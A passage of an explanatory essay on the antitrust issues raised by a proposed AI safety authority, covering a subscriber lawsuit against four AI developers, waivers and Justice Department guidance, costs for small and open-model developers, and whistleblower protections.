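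The legal argument closely follows the engineers' case. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the subscribers as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The subscribers don't deny the danger, and their lead lawyer warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. The two positions are largely compatible, since each company could slow down by itself, or Congress could make all of them do so. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The law generally lets rivals lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

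The companies' main defence is likely to be that they never made an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, a complaint that shows rivals acted alike must also give facts that suggest they agreed to. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, which suggests that the companies hadn't yet agreed on them. Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work helps the subscribers more, but he was describing work to provide confidence in safety, which could mean testing.

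The subscribers also have to show harm. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models during the autumn. Anthropic did delay training by six weeks, but it announced the delay as its own decision, and there is no public sign that the others promised to match it.

The known disputes so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and rely on an arbitration clause, which could have moved the dispute out of court. The users opposed this on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. As of early December, the court appears not to have ruled on whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

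Even a weak lawsuit can make companies cautious, because a successful antitrust plaintiff collects damages of three times the harm. If an illegal slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for six months (invented numbers), the harm would be $60 million and the damages $180 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the full amount.

### Does the authority need a waiver?

In an essay quoted by CBS News, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought the companies could begin without one. Both may be right, because the companies probably need a waiver to agree on a limit on the size or speed of training runs, but probably not to adopt common tests.

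Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether the requested antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and want a structure for safety talks that AI companies can use until the federal government takes the lead.

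In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. One expert thought a standards body could work under existing law. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

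One expert disagreed that existing law can sort good safety agreements from bad ones. The expert argued that this approach invites officials to weigh lost competition against safety, which the 1978 ruling in the engineers' case arguably forbids and which the antitrust agencies have no expertise in doing. The expert also preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

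Guidance could take the form of a business review letter. The companies would describe the planned authority to the Justice Department, which would say whether it currently intends to sue. A favorable reply would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could have sued anyway. Amodei's waiver wouldn't bind private plaintiffs either unless Congress passed it.

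Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for companies that notify the government of a joint research venture. They get case-by-case review and, if they lose a lawsuit, pay actual rather than triple damages. A 2004 law extended this to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a standards body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests and allow appeals. Three companies writing rules in private might not qualify, which is a good reason for them to let others in.

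A law that imposed the slowdown directly would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Amodei's second essay suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Subscribers could sue if three companies agreed on that wait themselves, but the companies would be obeying the law if Congress required it.

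### Who could afford the rules

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the standards body in a phone call during the summer, according to Scripps News. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg later helped write, creates no such body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them.

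David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote of Amodei's November plan that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the makers of many small custom models can't. In a hypothetical example, if membership and testing cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20%.

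An exemption for small companies would address much of this. Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for developers that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare, and SB 53 already exempts most small companies from its main requirements. But the exemption can't depend on size alone, because safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter, as Ya Libnan notes. A sensible rule would be based first on what a model can do, and would also help small developers pay for the tests.

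Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. If the authority required continuous monitoring after release, no open model could comply, however much its developer spent. The authority could instead require a result, such as a low risk that the model helps somebody make a weapon, and let developers choose how to achieve it. For open models, that might mean removing dangerous knowledge during training. Some open models still might not pass, but their developers would have a fair complaint only if the authority held closed models to an easier standard.

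Antitrust law offers outsiders some protection. In a 1988 case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lawful lobbying, even though governments routinely adopted the code. Developers of open models could bring a similar case if three companies with closed products wrote a standard that shut them out. Hassabis's original plan to include open-source representatives on the staff would reduce that risk, but reports about the current version don't confirm that it includes them.

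Sacks raised a different objection in August. He predicted that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues, and would hold the United States back against China. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The worry about queues has some merit, since a new authority would have few qualified testers. Deadlines for its decisions would help, as long as a missed deadline doesn't count as a pass.

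Anthropic's lead also makes people suspicious of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the company in front. This is a strong reason not to let the leading companies decide how fast development goes, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

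### Stricter members and people who report

The published accounts of the plan include no rule on whether a member with a stricter safety framework would have to keep it or could weaken its promises to match the common standard.

A floor clause, which sets a minimum that members may exceed, would fit antitrust law well. If the authority requires two weeks of outside testing and company A promises six, A can keep its promise and advertise it. The other members can choose whether to match A, so the companies still compete on safety. A rule that barred A from testing for more than two weeks would be much harder to defend, because it would stop A from offering customers a more thoroughly tested product.

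Binding every member to the strictest member's promise carries more antitrust risk than setting a shared minimum. One member could delay a rival's next release by six weeks, for example, by adding tests to its own framework, and the rival would have agreed to this in advance. An independent board could reduce this risk by reviewing the stricter promise and applying it to everyone only if the evidence showed that the extra testing was useful.

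A member's competitor clause could also undermine the authority. If the authority finds that one member has weak safeguards and tells the others, OpenAI might use the finding to help show that its clause allows it to relax its own safeguards. The authority should at least require any member that uses its findings in this way to publish its reasons.

The plan as reported also gives no protection to employees who report a breach. An engineer at OpenAI who told the authority about a skipped test would probably have no more protection than one who told METR.

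FINRA and INPO, the older models, work in industries where people who report breaches already have some protection. FINRA doesn't let brokers use confidentiality agreements to stop people from talking to it. Federal law forbids nuclear companies to punish workers who raise safety concerns with their employer or the regulator, so INPO doesn't have to supply that protection. The AI authority could write both rules into its membership contract and could let a dismissed employee enforce them directly. Otherwise the employee would have to rely on the authority to bring the case, even though the employer and its rivals fund it.

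A 2020 US statute bars companies from punishing employees or contractors who report a suspected criminal antitrust violation to the federal government or a supervisor. It could protect an engineer who reported that the authority's members had secretly agreed to limit output, but it might not protect one who reported that they had all secretly agreed to skip the safety tests.
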